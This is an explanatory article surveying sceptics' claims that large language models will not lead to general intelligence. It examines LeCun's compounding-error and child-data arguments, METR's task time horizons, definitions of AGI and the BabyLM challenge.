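# Predictions that large language models will not lead to general intelligence

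## What the sceptics claim and what a language model is

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text. They then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Many of the people who build LLMs expect further work on them to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Others think it will not. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, called LLMs "more of an off-ramp on the path to AGI" in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*.

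Chollet estimated that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years. He said it had ended the custom of publishing frontier research, so laboratories no longer learned from each other's best results, and had set off a rush into LLMs that drew money and talent away from everything else. By his reckoning, a thousand times fewer people worked on AI in 2015 and 2016, yet the field moved faster because they were trying more directions. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, had likewise called an LLM "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the way to human-level intelligence, as quoted in Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*.

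Both of Chollet's reasons concern the research community, and neither identifies a fault in the models. But his complaint about misdirected money assumes that LLMs have a fault that keeps them from leading to AGI. Judging that technical claim takes some knowledge of how developers build these systems.

### How developers build a language model

The first stage is pretraining. Software cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network receives a run of tokens and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program then looks up which token really came next and computes a penalty, the loss:

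$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, $\theta$ is the network's adjustable numbers (its parameters), and $p_\theta$ is the probability the network assigned to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text is "the cup fell and broke". If the network receives "the cup fell and" and assigns "broke" a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is −ln 0.5, about 0.69. The loss would be about 3.0 at a probability of 0.05, and about 0.11 at 0.9. The program shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this over an enormous number of tokens.

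The formula rewards a match with what some writer wrote, and has no term for truth or for the consequences of saying something. The two camps dispute, among other things, whether a network can get the loss very low without also learning a lot about cups.

Current coding models then go through a stage called midtraining. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), the model trains on hundreds of billions more tokens in this stage, many of them from long material about carrying out tasks in steps. A short round of supervised fine-tuning follows, in which the model imitates selected example answers. Developers have reason to keep this round short, because too much imitation can reduce what the model later gains from reinforcement learning.

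In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task many times and a program scores the attempts. Researchers call the rewards verifiable when the score comes from an automatic check, such as a passed software test or an accepted proof. Training makes the token sequences that earned reward more likely. The model can learn this way without a human answer to copy, because the score depends on the result and not on how the model reached it. "It just predicts the next word" is therefore a fair description of pretraining and of how a 2026 model still produces its output, one token after another, but it leaves out that later training selects for outputs that score well.

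The last part is the software around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness, and *Harness Engineering* (2026) defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model. The harness gives the model a task and some notes, the model writes a command, the harness runs it and pastes in the result, and the loop repeats. The model's parameters normally stay fixed throughout, so the system retains what it finds out from one day to the next only if it is in the notes. This is why several sceptics emphasise continual learning, which means lasting learning that happens during use.

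A harness can greatly change what a model achieves. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, even with expert guidance, failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known result in algebraic geometry. The same model inside a harness called Pharos found one in 20 hours without help. This is a selected case, and Pharos comes from Liu's own circle of collaborators.

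### The strong claim and the moderate claim

Some sceptics make the strong claim that language models are a dead end and that AGI needs a different foundation. Others make the moderate claim that language models will be part of AGI, but that scaling them with more data, computation and parameters is not enough without new ideas.

Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, presented LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as both denying that LLMs are a path to human-level intelligence. Their remarks at the World Economic Forum differ more than this suggests. LeCun said that training LLMs would never produce human-level intelligence. Hassabis said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs", which is compatible with an AGI built around a descendant of today's Gemini.

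Even the strong claim leaves language models a role. In a July 2025 conversation, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun expected future systems to keep using them to turn thoughts into language. Chollet wanted deep learning to guide a search carried out by other means. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and also a Turing Award winner, concedes least. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he rejected the idea that a language model could even serve as the base on which a system then learns from experience. All three think the central work of intelligence will happen in some other kind of machinery. The successor paradigm is the method that a sceptic expects to take over as the main route to AGI.

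The moderate claim has had wide support. A forum post, *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, cites a March 2025 survey of 475 AI experts by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The figure is weak evidence for the strong claim, though people sometimes cite it as support. A respondent who thinks that LLMs need one more good idea would also have answered "unlikely", and the survey predates most of the systems now in use. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, takes a similarly moderate position. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he expects that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what the models can do.

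The companies furthest ahead in AI disagree with the sceptics. Kahn reports that at Davos, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. In 2024, Freethink had counted Sam Altman of OpenAI among those who doubted that scaling up LLMs would lead to AGI, but by the time of Davos, Altman was saying that AI had begun to slip past AGI toward superintelligence.

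The table lists the main positions, including that of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised relying on neural networks alone. Chollet's entry gives his view as of 2024, which has since partly changed.

| Researcher | Fault seen in language models | What should come next | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | No grasp of the physical world, and no real planning | World models, which predict how a situation will change | Strong |
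| Richard Sutton | Imitation of people, with no goal and no learning from consequences | Agents that learn continually from their own experience | Strong |
| François Chollet | Stored patterns in place of adaptation to new problems | Program synthesis guided by deep learning | Strong |
| Gary Marcus | Unreliable reasoning and weak handling of abstract rules | Neurosymbolic systems, which join networks to explicit symbols | Strong |
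| Demis Hassabis | Gaps in continual learning, memory, planning and learning from few examples | Present models plus one or two breakthroughs | Moderate |

### What the claims do not say

Chollet told Patel he had been saying for years that scaling up deep learning would keep producing gains but would not lead to AGI. New records alone therefore do not refute him, although readers tend to take "dead end" to mean "about to stall".

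In November 2026, as Liu recounts, the mathematician L. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. He had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude, and he released it in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check each step. The proof would make anyone who had said that LLMs were finished look badly wrong, but it does little damage to the positions LeCun and Sutton had taken. LeCun had already set mathematics and perhaps coding apart as special cases in which people do their thinking on paper, and Sutton had told Patel that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the empirical world behaves. These distinctions make their claim narrower than the slogan suggests, because much of what people call cognitive work looks more like mathematics and code than like loading a dishwasher.

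The sceptics acknowledge that present systems have uses. LeCun told his 2025 audience that he uses LLMs himself. In Seoul in October 2026, he still said that the method does very well on code and mathematics, but that the next breakthrough would come from elsewhere, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). In 2024, Chollet allowed that memorization could automate almost anything, as long as the work does not change.

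The belief that AGI is far off is another separate claim. LeCun said in 2025 that machines might match or surpass people in nearly every domain within a decade, though he thought it would probably take longer, and he couldn't imagine even getting onto a good path in less than five years. Hassabis put AGI at five to ten years away. A person can hold the strong claim and still expect AGI in the 2030s by another route.

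### What counts as a language model, and as AGI

Some of the disagreement is about what "LLM" means. Van Duijn and colleagues use the term both for systems that handle only language and for any large transformer-based model that processes text, code, images or tool commands (the transformer is the standard network design). The strong claim is very safe if it is limited to language-only systems that learn from text prediction alone, since no leading company now relies on such a system. If it covers the broader group, including models with reinforcement learning (RL) and a harness, it is a bold prediction about most of the industry's work.

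When an interviewer suggested that LLMs would never reach human intelligence, LeCun answered that something will, and that by then "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". He may be right, but this also means that a series of modest changes to today's models could lead to AGI without anyone having to admit a mistake. The prediction is meaningful only if the person making it says beforehand how much change makes a new kind of system. A reasonable test is whether a network pretrained on token prediction is still the central component. People disagree about whether the systems of 2026 still count as LLMs by that test.

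Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favour judging whole systems, including their tools, in the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

"AGI" is no more settled. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it again independently in 2001. Current definitions differ in ways that change the verdict:

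- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Marcus is one of the co-authors. They weight ten abilities equally and leave out motor skills on purpose. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.
- Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, but they compare a system with a sample of adults on each one separately, and they do count control of a body or robot.
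- Hassabis wants all human cognitive capabilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. An AI would have to produce breakthrough conjectures as well as prove other people's.
- Chollet looks at how a system acquires skills: general intelligence is the ability to master any new problem quickly from very little data.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that the averaging used by Hendrycks and colleagues lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. With this averaging, a model that could never retain anything new might still score 90%. A sceptic whose main complaint is the lack of lasting learning is unlikely to consider that model 90% of the way to AGI.

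Chollet's definition differs more fundamentally from the others. He told Patel that a system can show any level of skill without intelligence, provided someone can describe the task exactly in advance. On that view, passing tests cannot establish that a system is intelligent unless it is also known how the system came to pass them. Burnell and colleagues look only at what a system can do, so a language model could meet their definition without meeting Chollet's.

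### What would count as evidence

A claim that something will never happen is hard to test, because one success refutes it but a failure shows only that the current model falls short. For example, today's LLMs cannot run a household robot, but this is equally consistent with LLMs never being able to and with their being able to in three years.

The clearest evidence against the strong claim would be a system built around a pretrained language model that does what the sceptics say such systems cannot. In 2024 Chollet set his condition as a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapts on the fly to a truly novel task, without its developers having trained it on puzzles made to anticipate the test. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% on the newest series of puzzles from the contest Chollet co-founded, using a harness that carries the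 model's own notes forward. This is the right kind of evidence, but its weight depends on how much the model's training had prepared it for these puzzles.

Evidence for the strong claim has to come mostly from rival systems. It would be persuasive if LLM-based systems stayed stuck on the same gap through several generations, despite more computation and more RL, while a differently built system closed it with less data. If adding a new learning method to a language model closes the gap, the moderate claim is right. If more scale and more RL close it with no new idea, both claims are wrong.

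Chollet's claim that LLMs have held back the field is harder to check, since nobody can rerun the years after ChatGPT with the money spread more evenly. But rival approaches are no longer short of money. LeCun left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds world models, and The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) puts its first funding round at a reported $1bn. If language models end up writing much of the code for whatever replaces them, some of the time spent on them will also have been useful.

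## The argument that errors build up with every word

Most objections to language models point to something the models have so far failed to do. LeCun also has one that is nearly pure arithmetic, and if it held, nobody would need to wait for experiments. He began presenting it in 2023, and it appears in the slides of a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). Suppose that every token a model writes has the same independent probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that an answer which has left the set never gets back in. Then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

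$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 0.01, the model picks an acceptable token 99 times in 100. An answer of 100 tokens, a short paragraph, is then correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct one time in 23,000. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the fault.

The arithmetic is correct, but agents built on language models now write many thousands of tokens during a task and often complete it correctly. Either $e$ is tiny or an assumption behind the formula is wrong, and there is good evidence for both.

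### The assumptions behind the formula

LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about the slide, according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. If errors were independent and occurred at a fixed rate, tasks of similar length would have similar pass rates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a very different pattern in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run were a coin toss, all six would agree on about 3% of tasks, rather than the observed two-thirds or so. Failures seem to cluster on particular tasks where the model lacks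 something it needs.

Assuming a constant $e$ is also unrealistic. Many tokens are almost determined by the preceding text, such as the second half of a long word or a closing bracket, while a few, such as those that set the method of a proof, largely determine whether the answer is right. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 each carry a 1% risk of error and the others carry none, the answer is right about 90% of the time. Better training also lowers $e$, and the formula sets no lower limit on it. For any given chance of success, halving $e$ roughly doubles the length of answer a model can produce.

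LeCun answers that training lowers the error rate only near the questions it covers. He told Fridman that developers could perhaps cover 80% of what people ask, but that the remaining prompts are so numerous and varied that some will always make a model produce nonsense. This is a claim about generalization, and the exponent does not support it. The claim also looks weaker than it did in 2024, because models now solve some previously unsolved research problems, which are far from the questions people commonly ask.

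The assumption that does most of the work is that a model which has gone wrong stays wrong. Suppose instead that at each token a model that is off track has a probability $r$ of noticing and getting back. Over a long answer, the chance of being on track at any given point settles at

$$\frac{r}{e+r}$$

With $e$ at 0.01 and $r$ at 0.1, that is 91%, whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or a million. These values are only illustrative. With $r$ at 0.001 the figure drops to 9%, but any $r$ above zero removes the exponential decline.

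LeCun's formula arguably already allows for this, because it refers to a set of correct answers rather than a single correct path. The set includes different ways to word an explanation or write a program. If only the final result matters, it also includes answers that contain a mistake followed by a correction. An answer then leaves the set only when no continuation could correct it, so by definition it cannot return. But on this reading $e$ is very small, because a model can nearly always write that the last step was wrong and try another. The figure of 1% is plausible for mistakes in general but far too high for mistakes that cannot be corrected.

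### How models repair mistakes

Reinforcement learning encourages models to make such corrections. If the program scores only the result, an attempt in which the model makes a mistake and corrects it earns the same reward as one with no mistakes, while an attempt in which the mistake remains earns nothing. Training therefore makes models more likely to check a solution by substituting it back into the equation, or to abandon a method that isn't working. A coding agent also receives error messages through its harness, so it does not have to find every fault by rereading its own work.

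Developers can also sample several answers and keep one that passes a check. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $m$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^m$. For LeCun's 100-token answer, which has a 37% success rate, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 99%.

For longer answers, the timing of checks greatly affects how many tokens a model needs. A model with an $e$ of 0.01 that writes 1,000 tokens, checks the whole answer and starts again after each failure would need about 23 million tokens on average to get one correct answer. If it checks every 100 tokens and redoes only the block that failed, it needs about 2,700. Both figures assume a perfect check. A test suite or a formal proof checker comes close to that, but there is no such check for an essay or a business plan. Resampling also helps much less on the tasks that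 GPT-5 failed every time than on those where its results varied.

### The complaint about fixed computation

LeCun has a related objection that does not depend on error rates. A model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, so it spends roughly the same computation on every token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. In the 2025 conversation transcribed by Digital Watch, he gave the example of a yes-or-no question. People think for longer when the question is difficult, but a model that must answer at once can't.

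He is right about a model that must answer at once. But he also told Fridman that the total computation is proportional to the number of tokens in the answer, so a model can compute more by writing more. A network with 92 layers can carry out at most 92 steps in sequence before it produces a token. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of working, it can carry out up to 920,000 steps, provided the written tokens record what the later steps need. Reasoning models work step by step in this way and get better results from the extra computation, as *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains. They also write more for harder problems.

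LeCun instead wants a system that searches for an answer among abstract representations and turns the result into words only at the end. His remaining argument is about efficiency and about which problems, besides mathematics and code, can be put into words. It may be strong for a robot clearing a table, but it is no longer an argument that language models cannot think for longer about harder questions.

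### METR's time horizons

If errors accumulated without remedy, the length of the tasks that language models can finish ought to be stuck. METR has published measurements of that length since March 2025, when Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each of them. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. It then has AI agents attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to each agent's results:

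$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

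The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours late that year, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling about every 3.6 months. Growth from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 would mean a doubling every 4.2 months, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

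The time horizon estimated for any single model is very uncertain. METR (2026), in notes on the limits of the method, gave Opus 4.5 a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The trend across models is more certain. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human timings, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those timings could still shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

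### From errors per word to errors per minute

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that a simple model fitted METR's early results. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by $h$, as in radioactive decay, so the time horizon is the agent's half-life. The model is the same as LeCun's formula, except that it measures a task's length in human minutes instead of tokens.

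For a horizon of $h$ minutes, the failure rate per minute is $\ln 2/h$. A horizon of 60 minutes gives 0.693/60, or roughly 1.2%, and a horizon of 27 hours (1,620 minutes) gives about 0.04%. So even on the model closest to LeCun's, the failure rate fell 27-fold in twenty months, while the systems still produced one token at a time. Success still declined with length, but that did not prevent this improvement, which involved no redesign in LeCun's sense.

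Ord has since withdrawn the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that adds a parameter $k$ for how the risk changes over the course of a task:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

A $k$ of 1 gives the constant rate, and a lower $k$ means the risk falls as the task goes on. Every model had a $k$ below 1, typically around 0.6, while the human professionals were at about 0.37. The table shows what these values imply for agents and people with the same horizon.

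| Length of task | Constant rate ($k$ = 1) | AI agents ($k$ = 0.6) | Humans ($k$ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Kwa and colleagues had also found earlier evidence against a constant failure rate. The task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was roughly a fifth of the length at which they succeed 50% of the time, whereas a constant rate predicts about a third.

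The falling risk might only reflect a mixture of tasks, rather than agents recovering from their errors. If an agent nearly always fails some kinds of task and easily passes others, its pooled success rate will drop quickly and then level off, even if the risk of failure doesn't fall during any single run. GPT-5 always passes some tasks and always fails others, which suggests that this accounts for at least part of the pattern. Human minutes are also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 human minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

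The value of $k$ hardly changed as models improved, which favours the sceptics. The gains came from a lower failure rate throughout the task, and people still do better than models on tasks far beyond their respective horizons. Ord thinks there is probably an important gap between people and models, though he warns that the data for any one model are noisy.

### Long tasks without a check

A 50% success rate is fine for a programmer who can run the tests and try again, but useless for work that has to be right the first time. At a constant failure rate, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. With a $k$ of 0.6, the limit is under a minute and a half. Both numbers are very uncertain. Ord notes that his preferred curve and METR's fit the data about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 at 99% reliability, and METR estimates that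 measuring performance at that level properly would take some 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

The gains have also been greatest where a program can check the result. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that recent progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. METR's November update included some of these harder-to-check tasks. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

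Models also fall short on ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how AI performs inside two leading companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. These results show that a long horizon on checkable tasks guarantees little about performance on other work, but they don't show that errors compound token by token, since a model may simply lack judgment or context from the start.

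LeCun's formula works best for irreversible actions, such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file. If $n$ counts those actions instead of tokens, an agent that gets each one right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 of them without a mistake.

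## What a child sees compared with what a model reads

LeCun's other well-known calculation is about what goes into a model. In a video clip that IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) described in November 2026, he says that a typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. At three bytes per token that comes to 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds up to 100, or 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old, meanwhile, has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second:

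$$16{,}000\ \text{hours} \times 3{,}600\ \frac{\text{seconds}}{\text{hour}} \times 2\times10^{6}\ \frac{\text{bytes}}{\text{second}} \approx 1.15\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

By the age of four, a child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that nobody will reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone.

### How the figures have changed

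In his 2024 Harvard slides, LeCun estimated that a child had seen 50 times more data than a language model had read. He assumed that the two million fibres in the optic nerves each carry 10 bytes a second, or 20 megabytes a second in all, and that the model had read 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each. At that rate, the child overtakes the model after 300 hours awake.

LeCun has since lowered his figure for the data rate of the eyes, and the amount of text has grown. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes a Newsweek interview in which he used one megabyte a second. The Decoder reports another version, from a debate with the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown, which gives a rate of 20 megabytes a second but a total of 10¹⁴ bytes. That total would need only about two megabytes a second.

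| Version | Rate through the optic nerves | Child's total by age four | Text total | Child's total divided by text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard slides, 2024 | 20 MB/s | 1,150 TB | 20 TB | 58 |
| Newsweek interview | 1 MB/s | 58 TB | 100 TB | 0.6 |
| Debate with Brown | 20 MB/s as reported | 100 TB | 100 TB | 1 |
| Clip described by IT之家 | 2 MB/s | 115 TB | 60–90 TB | 1.3–1.9 |

The lower rates are closer to those measured in animals. Two megabytes a second is 8 bits a second for each fibre, compared with the 80 assumed in the 2024 slides. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites recordings from guinea pigs in which two groups of the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve averaged 13 and 21 bits a second. Rabbit cells responding to flashes of light carried only two or three.

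The ratio has fallen from 58 to roughly 1 while LeCun's conclusion has stayed the same, so the conclusion can't have depended much on the ratio. He also often points out that a person would need 400,000 years to read all that text, but that figure reflects human reading speed, which doesn't limit a model.

### What a byte of vision is worth

By LeCun's method, a child who spends an hour looking at the bedroom ceiling takes in 7.2 gigabytes, as much as about 18,000 novels. Most of those bytes repeat what came a moment earlier. LeCun accepts that video is redundant, and *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records his reply that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. In self-supervised learning, a network learns by predicting one part of its data from another, without human labels. LeCun is right that this can't work on random noise, where no part helps predict the rest. But noise takes up as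 many bytes as any other data, so his reply also implies that a count of bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn.

The total also depends heavily on where in the visual system one measures the rate. *The restless brain* gives rates for several points between the eye and conscious awareness, and the table applies them to the same 16,000 hours.

| Where the measurement is taken | Bits per second | Total by age four |
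|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina | 10,000,000,000 | 72,000 TB |
| Optic nerves, on LeCun's current figure | 16,000,000 | 115 TB |
| Signals leaving the retina | 1,000,000 | 7 TB |
| Input layer of the primary visual cortex | 10,000 | 72 GB |
| Conscious awareness | 100 or less | 720 MB or less |
| Human behaviour | 10 | 72 MB |

The last row comes from a survey by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that they measured how much uncertainty a person removes each second about the outcome of a task. A typist who makes ten keystrokes a second produces 10 bits a second, because English is so predictable that each keystroke carries about one bit. Pressing a key harder adds no bits, because the text stays the same. Critics of LeCun's calculation can't simply replace his 115 terabytes with 72 megabytes, though,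 because a child can learn from watching a cup fall without doing anything.

Text can be compressed too. In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), Samuel Knoche recalculated the comparison using about 10 bits a second per fibre and allowed for the overlap between the two eyes. He assumed a text collection of 40 trillion tokens, with about 4 bits of information per token. On these assumptions, a 12-year-old has about 15 times as much visual information as the model has text, and a four-year-old has about four times as much. Both ratios would be lower if Knoche had also removed the repetition that builds up in what a child sees over hours and days.

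Fridman raised a related objection with LeCun in 2024. He suggested that language is already compressed, so a byte of it may hold far more about the world than a byte of vision. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun replied that people do much of their thinking in mental models that have little to do with language, as when they imagine turning a bottle on its side. Even if he is right about people, it doesn't show how much of such a model a network could reconstruct from text.

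LeCun thinks models lack a good way to learn from video. More visual data would be easy to get, since people upload about 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes, according to his slides. Leading models also already train on images as well as text. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says he had worked on predicting video for at least ten years before the same approach worked for text, and that video turned out to be much harder. His proposed remedy, JEPA, is a learning method, so it has to be judged by what it can do.

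### Blind children and what evolution supplies

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on Knoche's essay, roughly estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data going to the brain is visual. People born blind go without nearly all of the usual sensory data, but Byrnes points out that they are about as intelligent and competent as everyone else except at tasks that need sight. He adds that the same is true of people who are both deaf and blind.

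Blind children even learn words for seeing. *Language and Experience* (1985), by the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, describes a blind girl, Kelli, who took "look" to mean exploring something with her hands and "touch" to mean only making contact with it. Blindness removes almost all the data LeCun counts but leaves general intelligence intact, which is a stronger objection to his calculation than any dispute over bytes per second.

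It weakens his broader view less. He told Fridman that intelligence has to be grounded in some reality, which could be simulated. Blind children handle objects, move around and learn what their actions lead to. On this version of the argument, the kind of experience a learner has matters more than the amount of data it provides. But a coding agent that runs a program and reads the error message also learns what its actions lead to, though in a much more limited world than a child's.

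Children also start with what evolution has given them. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which at two bits each is 750 megabytes, and only a fraction of it concerns the brain. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) argues that this is far too small to hold the equivalent of a trained network, since leading models take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good goals to learn towards.

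Curiosity may be one of those goals. LeCun describes infants of about eight months throwing their toys off a high chair one after another and watching them fall. By ten months they have learned that objects fall, and a helium balloon fascinates them. A child partly chooses what to learn from next, whereas a model in pretraining gets the text its developers selected.

### Counting words instead of bytes

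Measured in words, a model takes in far more than a child. Knoche estimates that a 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, and an extrapolation from recordings of younger children gives only tens of millions. Assuming 2,000 words an hour, heard or read, Patel estimates about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words, which is 270,000 times Knoche's figure.

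In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank estimated that the models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language data as children do. He suggested that children might make up the difference through concepts they already have, what they see and hear alongside the words, and the social interaction of conversation.

LeCun's calculation and Frank's are compatible, because a child gets far fewer words than a model but a great deal of other experience. Frank's comparison is harder to dismiss, however, because blind and deaf people also learn language from a modest number of words. Patel notes that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in even less language than his figure of 200 million tokens.

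Bigger networks learn more from each word, and Knoche thinks this explains part of the gap. He puts the brain at about 150 trillion synapses, some 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Patel answers with a scaling law that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2022, known by the name of their model, Chinchilla:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

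Here $L$ is the loss after pretraining, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. A larger network shrinks the second term but does nothing to the third, which comes from limited data. Suppose that a developer starts with the most economical balance of parameters and data, then makes the network infinitely large. The amount of data needed for the same loss falls by a factor of

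$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With the published values of 0.34 for $\alpha$ and 0.28 for $\beta$, that factor is about 8.5, so increasing model size alone would close very little of a 270,000-fold gap.

The law describes one way of training, though, and the experiments behind it used networks far smaller than a brain. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training extremely large networks at a very high learning rate on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets. If that worked, neural networks would close the gap.

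### Language models on a child's ration of words

BabyLM, a yearly competition, tests how much of the gap better training can close. Its main track limits training text to 100 million words, and a smaller track limits it to 10 million. The tests include pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and the model should give the correct sentence a higher probability.

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues reported in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that the winning entries in the first round, held in 2023, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The winners were transformers that learned by filling in missing words. Many entrants tried giving their models easy text first and harder text later, as a parent or school might, but this mostly didn't help.

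*AI Learning Efficiency* argues that the basic method of LLMs is incompatible with learning language from only millions of tokens. This objection looks too strong, because a fairly ordinary network can do well on grammar with 100 million words. But the BabyLM tests demand much less than a conversation with a 12-year-old, and none of these small models can do the work people expect of ChatGPT.

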